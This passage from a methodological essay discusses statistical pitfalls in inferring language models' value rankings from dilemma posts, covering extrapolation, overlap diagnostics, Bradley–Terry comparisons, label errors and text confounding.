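Political scientists have met the same problem in questions about history. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) defines model dependence as the difference between the predictions of two models that fit about equally well where data are plentiful. In the invented table, the log-odds and multiplicative predictions differ by 11 percentage points.

They prove that the possible distance grows as the question moves away from the data. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two models' predictions, x the case in question, and X* a central point in the data where the models roughly agree. Assume that neither model's predictions can change faster than some fixed rate, k₁ for the first model and k₂ for the second. The gap at x can't exceed the change in g₁ between X* and x, plus the change in g₂, plus the gap at X*, which is close to zero. So, approximately,

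$$|g_1(x) - g_2(x)| \le (k_1 + k_2)\,\|x - X^*\|$$

This is an upper limit. Two models may still agree far from the data, but nothing in the data requires them to.

In King and Zeng's example, a linear model that estimates that one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000 also implies that fifty more years would raise it by $50,000. The confidence interval usually widens for the more distant prediction, but it is still valid only if the relationship stays linear. Comparing models more carefully doesn't help, because the data that would distinguish them don't exist. King and Zeng conclude that the analyst needs better data, better theory or a different question.

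Such questions can be common. King and Zeng examined a dataset of countries in different years and asked what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and every full democracy an autocracy. For 71.6% of the 5,814 cases, answering required extrapolation beyond the range of observed combinations. The data included autocracies similar enough to Poland in 1990 to support some inference about an autocratic Poland, but none similar enough to Canada in 1996. The harmless loyalty post is like Canada because the posts show what the model does when loyalty is at stake and when nobody gets hurt, but hardly ever when both are true.

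### More covariates, less overlap

The invented table has only one covariate, but a real analysis would need many, and each one splits the cells further. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* how demanding overlap becomes as the number of covariates grows.

They study strict overlap, which requires the propensity score to stay between some η and 1 − η, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition, because precision collapses when scores come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The condition seems to concern each post separately, but it also limits how much the two groups of posts can differ overall. If loyalty and convenience posts are equally common, and the p covariates are independent with a standard deviation of one, the result of D'Amour and colleagues becomes

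$$\text{average difference in means} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4}$$

For η = 0.1, the second square root is about 2.67. The groups can then differ by an average of at most 0.84 standard deviations per covariate with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100, and 0.08 with 1,000. So if an analyst records 100 independent features of each post, strict overlap requires loyalty posts and convenience posts to be fairly similar on the average feature. This is a demanding requirement for forum posts, where circumstances closely follow values.

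The bound describes the population of posts, so a larger sample doesn't relax it. It is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, since ten measures of harm that nearly always agree restrict the groups little more than one measure does. Covariates that are unrelated to which value opposes honesty also don't reduce overlap.

Another of their results is easier to apply. Under strict overlap, no classifier that uses the covariates to guess whether a post involves loyalty or convenience can be right more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. If some classifier is right 99% of the time, at most a tenth of the posts can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest are in thin regions, even if each covariate looks reasonably balanced on its own. Flexible methods can adjust for many covariates without a fixed formula, but D'Amour and colleagues point out that this flexibility makes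 them highly sensitive to poor overlap.

### Ranking two values through a third

An analyst can also extrapolate when no dilemma sets two values against each other. If some dilemmas set honesty against convenience and others set loyalty against convenience, the analyst can use the model's choices in both to compare honesty and loyalty indirectly, much as sports fans compare two teams that have played the same opponent.

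The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) survey in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each value i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

In the invented table, honesty beats convenience in 80% of the harmless posts, so if convenience has a strength of 1, honesty has a strength of 4. Suppose that, in other harmless posts, loyalty beats convenience 75% of the time, which gives loyalty a strength of 3. The model then predicts that honesty beats loyalty in 4/7, or 57%, of harmless posts, even though no post pits one against the other.

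Both comparisons with convenience must come from posts in which nobody gets hurt. If loyalty were compared with convenience only in posts where somebody gets hurt, harm would distort the ranking just as it distorts the raw rates. "Convenience" must also mean the same thing in both comparisons, rather than avoiding an awkward afternoon in one and avoiding a cancelled holiday in the other.

The comparisons must also form a connected graph, in which each value is a dot and a line joins any two values that have been compared. If work values have been compared only with each other, and family values only with each other, the graph splits into two pieces. Multiplying every strength in one piece by 10 would not change any predicted result within either piece, so, as in the interaction problem, the data can't determine how the two pieces compare.

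Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result showing that finite estimates also require that, however the values are divided into two groups, some value in each group has beaten one in the other. A value that never loses, for example, gets an infinite estimated strength. A prior (an assumption about likely strengths made before seeing the data) makes the estimates finite, but if the graph is disconnected, the prior also determines how its pieces compare.

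Such rankings are widely used. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, uses a Bradley–Terry model to rank AI systems from users' votes between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and showed that such removals can violate the method's assumptions and make the ranking less reliable.

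*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* ranks 16 values from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains, the ranking uses Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Dilemmas rarely test one value at a time, so each choice counts as a win for every value that supports the chosen action and a loss for every value that supports the rejected one. This links the values well through comparisons, but two values that always support the same actions will get similar scores.

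### Are models' preferences transitive?

Indirect ranking assumes transitivity. In its simplest form, this means that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. This simple form isn't enough to rank honesty against loyalty in the example above, because both beat convenience.

Bradley–Terry implies a stronger form, in which the model must also prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C. With the rates above, honesty's share against loyalty would then be between 50% and 80%. The exact figure of 57% depends on the full formula.

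The evidence on whether language models have coherent preferences is mixed but mostly unfavourable. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had fewer preference cycles when comparing possible states of the world, which suggests that preferences become more coherent as models grow. However, *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found cycles among Schwartz's values in nearly all the models it tested.

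Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. They sorted the violations into six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. A single ranking could describe 36 of the sets, but the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or the failures of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons.

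When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, with loyalty violations as the least wrong. For three of those four, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any of the model's individual sets. A pooled ranking of values may look much more stable than the choices behind it. However, the researchers ran the models without extended reasoning, and models that reason first might be more consistent.

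The stronger form of transitivity fails more clearly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on jokes, factual comparisons and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all their tests, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the violations, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted choices better. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 4 31B, which needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas.

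Intransitivity matters more in some domains than in others. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) compared Bradley–Terry with a model that allows cycles. The model with cycles correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out matches in the video game StarCraft II, against 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In professional tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%.

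An analyst of dilemmas could run a similar check by hiding the result for a pair of values that do meet, predicting it through other values, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. If the predictions were good for many hidden pairs, we could trust the method more for the pair that never meets. That still wouldn't be proof, because the pair of honesty and loyalty may be missing from harmless posts for a reason that also makes it unusual. On present evidence, an indirect ranking might show that one value is much stronger than another, but we can conclude very little from a prediction as close to even as 57%.

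### When extrapolation is defensible

These objections could be raised against most of statistics. Ring and Schomaker observe that a continuous covariate can take more values than any sample contains, so the analyst has no data at almost every value and must fill in the gaps. Even applying a result to next month's posts assumes that they will resemble last month's. Since such assumptions are so common, the useful question is how much of the answer comes from them and whether there is any reason to believe them.

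Inferring a missing combination is more reliable when the observed cases are close to it. If an analyst records harm on a scale from none to severe, many of the loyalty posts may involve only slight harm, and the step from slight harm to none is shorter than the step in the invented table. The inference still assumes that the model's response doesn't change abruptly at zero harm, which is doubtful if the model treats "nobody gets hurt" as a separate category.

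A theory can also justify the form of the statistical model. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the effect is the same for everyone, an analyst can estimate it wherever there is overlap and apply it elsewhere. For language models, theory probably best supports a model in which each value has a constant effect on the log-odds. A language model that answers "A" or "B" computes a score for each, and the difference between the scores is the log-odds of its answer. If each value added to one of the scores, the log-odds model would be right for a single post. But the scores come from many layers of nonlinear computation, so it isn't safe to assume that the values add. Even if they did, the log-odds model might not fit the table, which averages over thousands of different posts. An effect that is constant in log-odds for each post is generally not constant for the averages.

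Sometimes the choice of model hardly matters. If harmless posts made up 2% of the collection instead of 40%, the 11-point disagreement between the log-odds and multiplicative models would change the overall average by about 0.2 points rather than 4.5. A rough conclusion may also survive when an exact one doesn't. All three regression models predict that loyalty lowers the rate of honest choices in harmless posts, though the tree that predicts 80% does not. (Reporting the whole range of possible answers is a more systematic way to do this.)

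King and Zeng also allow extrapolation. In a reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), they accept that their tests may be too cautious when an analyst's untestable assumptions are correct. If the question is important enough, an analyst can answer it conditionally and report how much the answer depends on the model. For the invented table, the analyst could report that the rate is 60% if loyalty lowers the honesty rate by the same number of percentage points whether or not anyone gets hurt, and 51% if it changes the odds by the same factor, but could not defend reporting only 60%, plus or minus 2 points.

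## How to find the thin regions

The missing combination in the invented table is easy to see because the table has only four cells. A real collection has many more covariates, so an analyst has to search for the gaps. It makes sense to start with counting, which takes the least work, and to try every other check on the invented table too, because several popular ones miss its gap.

### Joint counts

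An analyst can begin by tabulating the value contrast against each covariate that might affect the choice, such as harm from silence, harm from telling, the severity of the harm and the closeness of the people. If the contrast and the covariate were independent, we would expect each cell to contain

$$\frac{\text{row total} \times \text{column total}}{\text{all posts}}$$

The invented table has 4,000 loyalty posts and 4,020 posts in which nobody gets hurt, so we would expect 4,000 × 4,020 / 10,000 = 1,608 posts with both features. The actual number is 20, about one-eightieth of that.

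The analyst needs both the expected and the actual count. If the expected count is 0.5 and the cell is empty, the sample is too small to show whether the two features occur together less often than chance would predict. If the expected count is 8,000 and the actual count is 500, they clearly do, but 500 posts are still enough for a decent estimate.

Ring and Schomaker accept that cross-tabulation can detect gaps when the data are binary and simple enough. It becomes unwieldy with many covariates, as in the smoking study, which has two million combinations.

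Tables of two features at a time are manageable but can miss a gap that involves three features. For example, 300 harmless loyalty posts would look like plenty even if all of them were about close friends and none about colleagues. The analyst should also choose a few three-way tables in advance, based on which circumstances seem likely to change the model's choice.

### Variance inflation and condition numbers

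Many analysts use the variance inflation factor to detect bundled predictors. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other predictors in the model predict a given one. Values above 5 or 10 usually cause concern. For loyalty and harm in the invented table, the factor is 1.8. The condition number, which measures how close the whole set of predictors is to being redundant, is about 4, below the usual warning level of 30.

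Neither figure would cause concern, and both barely change if we delete the 20 posts. The set of 1,000 posts described earlier, in which loyalty and harm have a correlation of 0.8, has no gap, since there are posts on both sides of every comparison, but its variance inflation factor is higher, at 2.8.

This happens because the factor depends only on the columns in the model, and an additive model has no column for loyalty and harm together. If the analyst adds the interaction, the factor for loyalty rises to 121, because only the 20 posts keep the loyalty and interaction columns from being identical. If that cell were empty, the factor would be infinite. The check therefore detects a gap only when the analyst has already thought to include the relevant interaction, and in that case counting the posts would be simpler.

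### Propensity scores, weights and effective sample size

The harmless posts have a propensity score of 20/4,020, or 0.5%. Weighting gives each loyalty post a weight of one divided by its score, so that the 4,000 loyalty posts can represent all 10,000 posts. Each of the 20 harmless loyalty posts gets a weight of 201, and each of the other 3,980 gets about 1.5. If the model had chosen differently in one of the 20, the weighted rate of honest choices would change by two percentage points.

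The effective sample size expresses this loss of information as a number of posts:

$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{20 \times 201^2 + 3{,}980 \times 1.5025^2} \approx 122$$

The 4,000 loyalty posts carry about as much information as 122 posts with equal weights. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, objects that this formula treats the weights as constants, although the weights and the outcomes both depend on the covariates. Hofstede recommends comparing the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance in a randomised experiment. The objection makes little difference in this example, because calculating the variance directly gives an effective sample size of about 115 if the true rate in the thin cell is 60%.

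A more serious weakness appears if we delete the 20 posts:

| | With the 20 posts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation factor, no interaction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Effective number of loyalty posts | 122 | 3,980 |
| Average stabilised weight of loyalty posts | 1.00 | 0.60 |

All the remaining loyalty posts have the same weight, so the effective sample size rises to 3,980, the maximum possible, even though the dataset has just lost its only information about loyalty without harm. Hofstede found a similar problem in simulations with 500 observations and five covariates. As the two groups moved apart, the effective sample size correctly fell at first. Once the distance between their averages exceeded about 2, it became unreliable, and for one common estimator it rose again until it equalled the full sample size.

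The average stabilised weight does reveal an empty cell. The analyst calculates it by multiplying each weight by the overall share of loyalty posts and averaging the results, which should give a figure close to 1. Without the 20 posts, the average is 0.60, because the loyalty posts then represent only the 60% of posts in which somebody gets hurt. But with them it is exactly 1, so the analyst needs both figures.

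With many covariates, the analyst has to estimate the scores with a model, and the model's settings affect whether a gap shows up. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest on their table of 246 people, in which all 15 members of one group took the action. When each final branch of a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimated scores were close to the logistic regression scores, none of which were zero. When the minimum was five, the forest could estimate a probability of zero, which makes the weights undefined. Neither setting is wrong, but an analyst who tried only one might not notice the problem.

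### Decision trees that describe the gap

Extreme scores identify individual posts, as Chatton and colleagues point out, but they don't explain what those posts have in common. A decision tree can describe an unsupported region in words. Chatton and colleagues use an algorithm called positivity regression trees, which would work like this for dilemmas:

1. For each covariate, fit a tree that predicts whether a post involves loyalty or convenience.
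2. Examine every group of posts that the trees form. Flag a group if it contains at least some minimum share of the sample (say 1%) and the probability of one side of the contrast is below a threshold.
3. Set aside the covariates that produced a flag and repeat the search with pairs of covariates, then with trios if the analyst wants to go that far.

The algorithm's threshold is 5/(√n ln n), where n is the sample size, a formula other researchers had proposed for limiting extreme weights. For 10,000 posts it gives 0.54%, so the algorithm would report something like "nobody gets hurt: 4,020 posts, 0.50% loyalty". It only narrowly catches this group. With 22 loyalty posts instead of 20, the share would be 0.55% and the algorithm would report nothing, so an analyst should also look at groups just above the threshold.

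Chatton and colleagues applied the method to 6,224 university students in a study of childhood exposure to violence and later violence towards a partner. They found no unsupported groups for childhood exposure itself. For one question, they also fixed the students' religious involvement at its highest level, and there they found 14 unsupported groups. One consisted of 57 students who had been exposed to violence and had two parents with below-average education. Only 2% of them were highly religious, just under the threshold of 2.1%. The researchers judged that this gap was due to chance, because people can be highly religious whatever their parents' education.

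Several of the other groups had only 12 or 13 students, none of them highly religious. If the true share were 10%, a group of 12 would contain no highly religious students about 28% of the time. The algorithm examines many groups, so some of these flags are probably due to chance. It can also miss gaps that involve more covariates than the analyst allows, or groups below the minimum size. It sets aside any covariate that produces a flag, so once it has flagged harm, it won't look for narrower gaps involving harm.

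Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, build statistical tests into the tree. Their method splits the data by the covariate whose average differs most, relative to its spread, between the two sides being compared. It chooses the cut-off with the smallest p-value in a Fisher's exact or chi-squared test. It then corrects for the number of tests (usually with the Holm procedure), removes branches without a significant split, and marks the final groups that lack overlap. On the invented table, it would split by harm, which is present in 99.5% of loyalty posts and 33% of convenience posts.

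The p-values show whether a split is likely to be real, but not whether a group has enough posts, so the analyst also has to look at the counts. With many thousands of posts, even a trivial imbalance will be significant. With only ten harmless posts about colleagues, none of which involves loyalty, the test may well find nothing even though the cell is empty. If a fifth of similar posts involve loyalty, a sample of ten would contain no loyalty posts 11% of the time.

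### Values scored by intensity

Some labellers score loyalty and harm on a scale, such as 0 to 10, instead of recording whether they are present. With several such scores, few posts have the same combination, so a table of cells is less useful. One alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the observed points. King and Zeng used this idea to decide which questions about countries required extrapolation.

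*Everything all at once* (Rudolph, Inose and colleagues, 2025) used a convex hull to check whether reducing exposure to some of seven classes of pesticide by 20% would produce combinations outside the range of the data. Two of the herbicides had little correlation with each other or with the other pesticides, yet reducing both put more than 16% of the points outside the hull. Most of these were only slightly outside, and just 2.7% of all points were more than 0.05 away on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulation with two uncorrelated exposures, 23% of points were more than 0.05 away.

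The hull depends only on the outermost points, so it can also contain large empty areas. If we plot the invented table with loyalty on one axis and harm on the other, the four cells are the corners of a square. A single post in the corner for loyalty without harm, even a mislabelled one, is enough to make the hull cover the whole square.

Ring and Schomaker count nearby observations instead. For each case they want to predict, they give every observed case a weight between 0 and 1 based on its similarity to that case, and the sum of the weights is the number of "effective data points". As a rule of thumb, they give a weight of one half to a case that differs by one standard deviation in a single covariate. With the bell-shaped curve they recommend, a case that differs by two standard deviations gets a weight of 1/16. They also suggest a worst-case version that halves all these distances.

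The choice of distance can matter a great deal. Suppose the 1,000 loyalty posts closest to the harmless case differ from it only in harm, by two standard deviations. They provide 62.5 effective data points under the default rule but only 0.015 in the worst case. Which figure to use depends on the doubt raised earlier about whether the model's response changes abruptly at zero harm. In an example from Ring and Schomaker, knowing how well someone 1.81 metres tall does in job interviews lets us make a good guess about someone 1.80 metres tall, but that one centimetre may determine who can walk upright through a 1.80-metre door.

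Their simulations show how to interpret a low count. They generated 350 observations with one binary covariate and a continuous treatment. When the two groups defined by the covariate were completely separate, the effective number of observations was close to zero and both estimation methods were far from the truth. When the groups barely overlapped, the count was again low, but a regression model whose form suited the data still did well, while a more flexible method did not. So a low count doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, but it does mean that the estimate depends on the form of the model. (With hundreds of covariates, such as the numbers that represent a whole text, almost every count will be low.)

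### The parametric bootstrap

The checks so far look for gaps but don't measure how much those gaps distort the final estimate. To measure the distortion, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, recommend a simulation called the parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits one model to predict which side of the contrast a post shows and another to predict the choice. The analyst then assumes both models are true and calculates the true effect from them. Next, the analyst simulates thousands of datasets from the models and applies the estimator to each. The estimated bias is the average difference between the resulting estimates and the true effect.

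Wang, Petersen and colleagues (2006) introduced the method earlier, in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*. In one test with a true effect of 1, the weighting estimator's actual bias was −0.127 and the bootstrap estimate was −0.109. They also found that capping extreme weights can increase bias. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and severe imbalance, the estimated bias was about 0.03 with the original weights and 0.29 when weights were capped at 10.

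Wang and colleagues then applied the method to data on how reliably HIV patients took their medication. Pill boxes seemed to improve adherence by about four percentage points, and the estimated bias was only about 1% of the effect. For once-daily treatment, weighting gave an improvement of 2.9 points while two other estimators gave 0.1 points, and the estimated bias was nearly 850% of the effect. That percentage is so large mainly because the bias is divided by a tiny effect. The bias itself was about one percentage point, which explains only part of the disagreement between the estimators.

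The analyst must simulate the treatment, here the value contrast, anew for each dataset. Copying it from the original posts along with the covariates can create a gap, because each set of covariate values then occurs only with its original treatment (Shaw, 2025). In van der Laan's (2025) simulations with 100 observations, a weighting estimator had a bias of −19.65% when the treatments were copied and 2.08% when they were simulated anew.

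The bootstrap's main weakness is that it relies on the fitted models. If an analyst simulates choices from an additive regression and then analyses them with the same regression, the estimated bias will be close to zero, whatever the real rate in the missing cell. The problem also affects weighting, as the invented table without its 20 posts shows. A typical weighting estimator would give an honesty rate of 70% for loyalty posts, because the only loyalty posts left involve harm. The estimated bias would be 4 points if the regression predicted 60% for the missing cell, and 8 points if it predicted 51%.

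If the 20 posts were included, almost no simulated dataset would have an empty cell. The average error would then be close to zero, and only the wide spread of the estimates would reveal the problem. Ring and Schomaker regard the bootstrap as a warning sign, which seems right, since a large estimated bias is a reason to worry even though a small one is not much reassurance.

### Structural gap or chance gap?

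Once the analyst has found a gap, they can test whether the situation is conceivable by trying to write a post that would fill the cell. Suppose a friend serves a cake from a shop and says it's homemade, and another guest asks you who baked it. Honesty conflicts with loyalty, and it is hard to see who would be hurt by either answer, so harmless loyalty dilemmas are conceivable. The same exercise fails for loyalty to a complete stranger. The analyst should also read the coding instructions, because a definition alone can leave a cell empty, as with "revelation".

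Ring and Schomaker argue that structural gaps are extremely rare, because even forbidden treatments occasionally happen, and they would treat most of the standard examples as extreme chance gaps. Zivich and colleagues are willing to call such gaps structural. In practice, an analyst of forum posts needs to know whether collecting more posts would help fill the gap.

To test whether a gap is structural, the analyst can collect more posts from the same forum and see whether the cell fills. Repeatedly taking smaller samples from the existing posts doesn't work, because half of the collection will contain about half of the 20 posts whatever the reason for the gap. If the cell stays empty, the analyst can still estimate how rare the combination is. When none of n posts shows a feature, its true share is probably below 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). If none of 4,000 loyalty posts is harmless,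 probably fewer than 0.075% of such posts are. If none of 40,000 is, the limit falls to 0.0075%, and it may be sensible to treat the gap as structural for that forum.

### False support from label errors

Larger samples can mislead, however, because the number of label errors grows too. If coders miss harm in 0.5% of the 4,000 loyalty posts, those errors could account for all 20 posts in the cell, even if it is truly empty. (Chance variation would usually put the number between 11 and 29.) With ten times as many posts, about 200 would land there by mistake, and the cell would appear to be filling up.

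These 20 miscoded posts are worse than no posts, because they would create an apparent interaction that comes entirely from coding mistakes. Somebody does get hurt in them, so the model will probably choose honesty in about 70% of them, as it does in the other loyalty posts. The analyst would then conclude that loyalty lowers the honesty rate by 20 points when somebody gets hurt but by only 10 points when nobody does. None of the checks above can distinguish these posts from correctly coded ones.

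The coders may also mistake convenience for loyalty. The same error rate among the 4,000 harmless convenience posts would add another 20 misclassified posts to the cell, and these would have an honesty rate of about 80%.

The effect of the errors depends on how many genuine posts the cell contains. The following table covers only missed harm, again in 0.5% of the loyalty posts that involve harm.

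| Genuine harmless posts among 4,000 loyalty posts | Posts with missed harm | Share of the cell that is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 19 | 91% |

Every post in a cell can therefore be mislabeled even when overall accuracy is 99.5%. Real labels are probably less accurate than that. Reviewers in the study by Chen and colleagues rejected 8% of the value labels they checked, and if coders missed harm that often, the cell would contain 320 mislabeled posts.

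A second labeller would help, but less than if the two labellers' mistakes were independent. Harm that one labeller misses is likely to be subtle, so the other may miss it too, especially if both are language models. If their mistakes were independent and each missed harm in 0.5% of posts, both would miss it in only 0.1 of the 4,000 posts on average.

### Reading the posts and reporting the gaps

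Somebody therefore has to read the posts in a thin cell. Reading 20 posts takes perhaps an hour. Ideally, two people would read them without knowing what the model chose, and write down who would be hurt if the truth stayed hidden and what kind of loyalty is at stake. They should also note whether the posts resemble each other, because a cell in which 15 of the 20 posts are about surprise parties is mostly evidence about surprise parties.

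The readers should also check a random sample from the neighbouring cell, because the coders may have labelled some harmless posts as harmful. If a sample of 300 from the 3,980 loyalty posts labelled as harmful contains no such mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 1% by the same 3/n rule. Up to 40 harmless posts could then be in the wrong cell, twice as many as the thin cell appears to contain.

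Researchers in other fields often don't report such checks. According to *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of intensive care studies, 68% of the studies did not mention positivity and only 25% reported checking for violations.

A study of forum dilemmas should at least publish the number of posts in every cell of the main comparison, before and after the readers' corrections, and the minimum number it considers enough. It should also report the share of the target population whose covariates fall in thin regions, which shows how much the estimand depends on them. In the invented table, this share is 40.2% for the average over all posts and zero for the average over posts in which somebody gets hurt. If the readers found that only six of the 20 posts were genuine, the study would have to report that about 40% of its overall loyalty estimate depended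 on the model's choices in six posts.

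## When adjusting for the whole text creates the gap

Counting cells covers only recorded covariates, and an analyst may worry about confounders that nobody recorded. When the judge is a language model, the analyst may be tempted to adjust for the whole text. The model receives only the post and the instructions, so any feature of a dilemma that affects its choice must be in the text, and adjusting for all of it can't leave out a confounder.

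But the text also contains the value contrast. Anyone who reads the post about the friend's affair can tell that it sets honesty against loyalty, so its propensity score given the full text is 1, while the score of a post about an awkward afternoon is 0. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, point out that adjusting for the exact words would require two documents with the same words, only one of which has the feature under study, and no such pair can exist.

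In practice, analysts adjust for an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, but this hardly helps. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a text was high or low in the feature under study.

A plot of the resulting propensity scores has one spike near 0 and another near 1, much as it would if loyalty posts and convenience posts had nothing in common. But suppose half the posts of each kind involved harm, and nothing else affected the model's choice. Every cell would contain posts and standardising over harm would work, yet the embedding would still separate the two kinds of post because they use different words. The lack of overlap is real only when the posts themselves lack a combination, such as loyalty without harm.

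### Reducing a text to two numbers

The term "apparent" comes from Gui and Veitch (2022), *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They ask, for example, whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. They divide the text into three parts: one that depends only on the treatment, politeness; one that depends only on other properties, such as the topic; and one that depends on both. The part that depends only on politeness can't confound the comparison, so the analyst can discard it. This removes the information that makes the treatment perfectly predictable.

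Let C stand for the two parts that remain. Gui and Veitch's estimand is a "controlled direct effect", the average change in the outcome when the treatment changes and C stays the same. In the notation used for dilemmas, it equals

$$E_{C \mid A=1}\big[E(Y \mid A=1, C) - E(Y \mid A=0, C)\big]$$

under three conditions:

1. The text divides in the way described and contains every common cause of the treatment and the outcome.
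2. There is overlap given C, so texts with the same C can fall on either side.
3. Readers perceive the treatment that the writer intended.

The average covers texts with A = 1, which here means loyalty posts. In the invented table, 99.5% of those posts involve harm, so we would learn almost nothing about harmless loyalty even from a perfect estimate.

Nobody observes C directly, so Gui and Veitch replace it with two numbers for each text, the expected outcomes with and without the treatment. Both depend on the text only through C, so together they can't contain more information about the treatment than C does. The propensity score given the two numbers is an average of propensity scores given C. Since those scores are strictly between 0 and 1, their average is too.

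The estimation has three steps:

1. Train a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict the outcome, with a separate output for each side of the contrast. A further output predicts the treatment, which discourages the network from discarding confounders.
2. Estimate each text's propensity score from its two predicted outcomes alone.
3. Combine the predictions and the scores in a formula that uses the scores to correct errors in the predictions.

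Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star ones. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effect. With strong confounding, little noise and a true effect of 1, the raw comparison was off by 2.14, the outcome predictions alone by 0.38, and the full method by 0.06. In two of the eight settings, each with weak confounding or no true effect, the gain was small or negative, and in one of them the error rose from 0.08 to 0.11. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, though the intervals from the outcome predictions alone almost never did. The test was also fairly easy, with one yes-or-no confounder and true propensity scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

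The first step is the weak point. For dilemmas, the output for loyalty would be trained only on loyalty posts but would also have to predict choices for convenience posts. The theory requires that the network not use the words that distinguish the two kinds of post, and nothing in the training ensures this.

Tierney and colleagues tested this on texts they had designed to overlap. Participants wrote political arguments with or without intellectual humility, and other participants edited each argument to reverse its humility and change nothing else. The researchers then introduced confounding by selecting texts by how respectful they were and adjusting the outcomes to match. In all 100 simulated datasets, for each of six outcomes, Gui and Veitch's method gave at least one text a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, so the estimate could not be computed. After the researchers trimmed or capped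 the extreme scores, the estimates resembled the raw differences.

A weighting method that used only word counts came close to the true effect, but a regression on the same word counts did not recover it. These results don't show that crude representations are safer in general.

### What a classifier's error rate implies

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measure how much a representation gives away. Let b be the representation of a post and e the probability that the post involves loyalty, given b. The irreducible error is

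$$R = E[\min(e, 1-e)]$$

This is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when it guesses the contrast from b. For any a between 0 and 1/2,

$$P(a \le e \le 1-a) \le \frac{R}{a}$$

Every post with a score between a and 1 − a contributes at least a to the average R, so a times the share of such posts can't exceed R.

Nobody knows R exactly, but it can't be higher than the error rate of any actual classifier. The bound therefore works like the classifier limit of D'Amour and colleagues. If a classifier has a 2% error rate on posts it wasn't trained on, at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of posts can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

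But a high error rate is not reassuring. In the invented table, the best guess from harm alone is "convenience" when nobody gets hurt and "loyalty" when somebody does. That guess is wrong for 20 + 2,000 of the 10,000 posts, so R is 20.2%. The bound for scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is then 202%, which rules out nothing, even though 40.2% of the posts have a score of 0.5%.

Neubrander and colleagues compare R with R*, the irreducible error when the classifier is given only the true confounders. If R is smaller than R*, the representation contains more information about the contrast than the adjustment requires. If R is larger, the representation omits some confounding. They treat equality as a sign that the representation is faithful, but equality could also result from two faults that offset each other, and R* is unknown.

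### Masking the words that define the contrast

Their remedy is to remove the words that define the treatment before computing the representation. If the treatment is positive or negative sentiment, for example, the analyst removes words such as "loved" and "hated" but keeps "book" and "movie".

The simplest version deletes the words. If the remaining text contains no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders provide, every new propensity score is an average of true scores, so it must lie within the same limits. Deletion suits methods that only count words. Language models also use word order, so for them Neubrander and colleagues replace each word with a placeholder instead.

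Placeholders have a weaker guarantee because their pattern can reveal the treatment. If every treated text has one placeholder and the others have none, a classifier can identify the treated texts by the placeholder alone. Neubrander and colleagues therefore train the network on masked texts, so it cannot learn which hidden words go with which treatment, and then apply it to the original texts. In three of four settings, this gave a lower mean squared error (a measure that combines bias and variability) than applying the network to masked texts.

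In 1,000 simulations with artificial documents and a true effect of 0.5, a weighting estimator gave these results:

| Text used for adjustment | Average bias | Scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw comparison) | 0.110 | not applicable |
| Full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Masked text | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| Full text with all linear information about the treatment erased | 0.110 | 0.02% |

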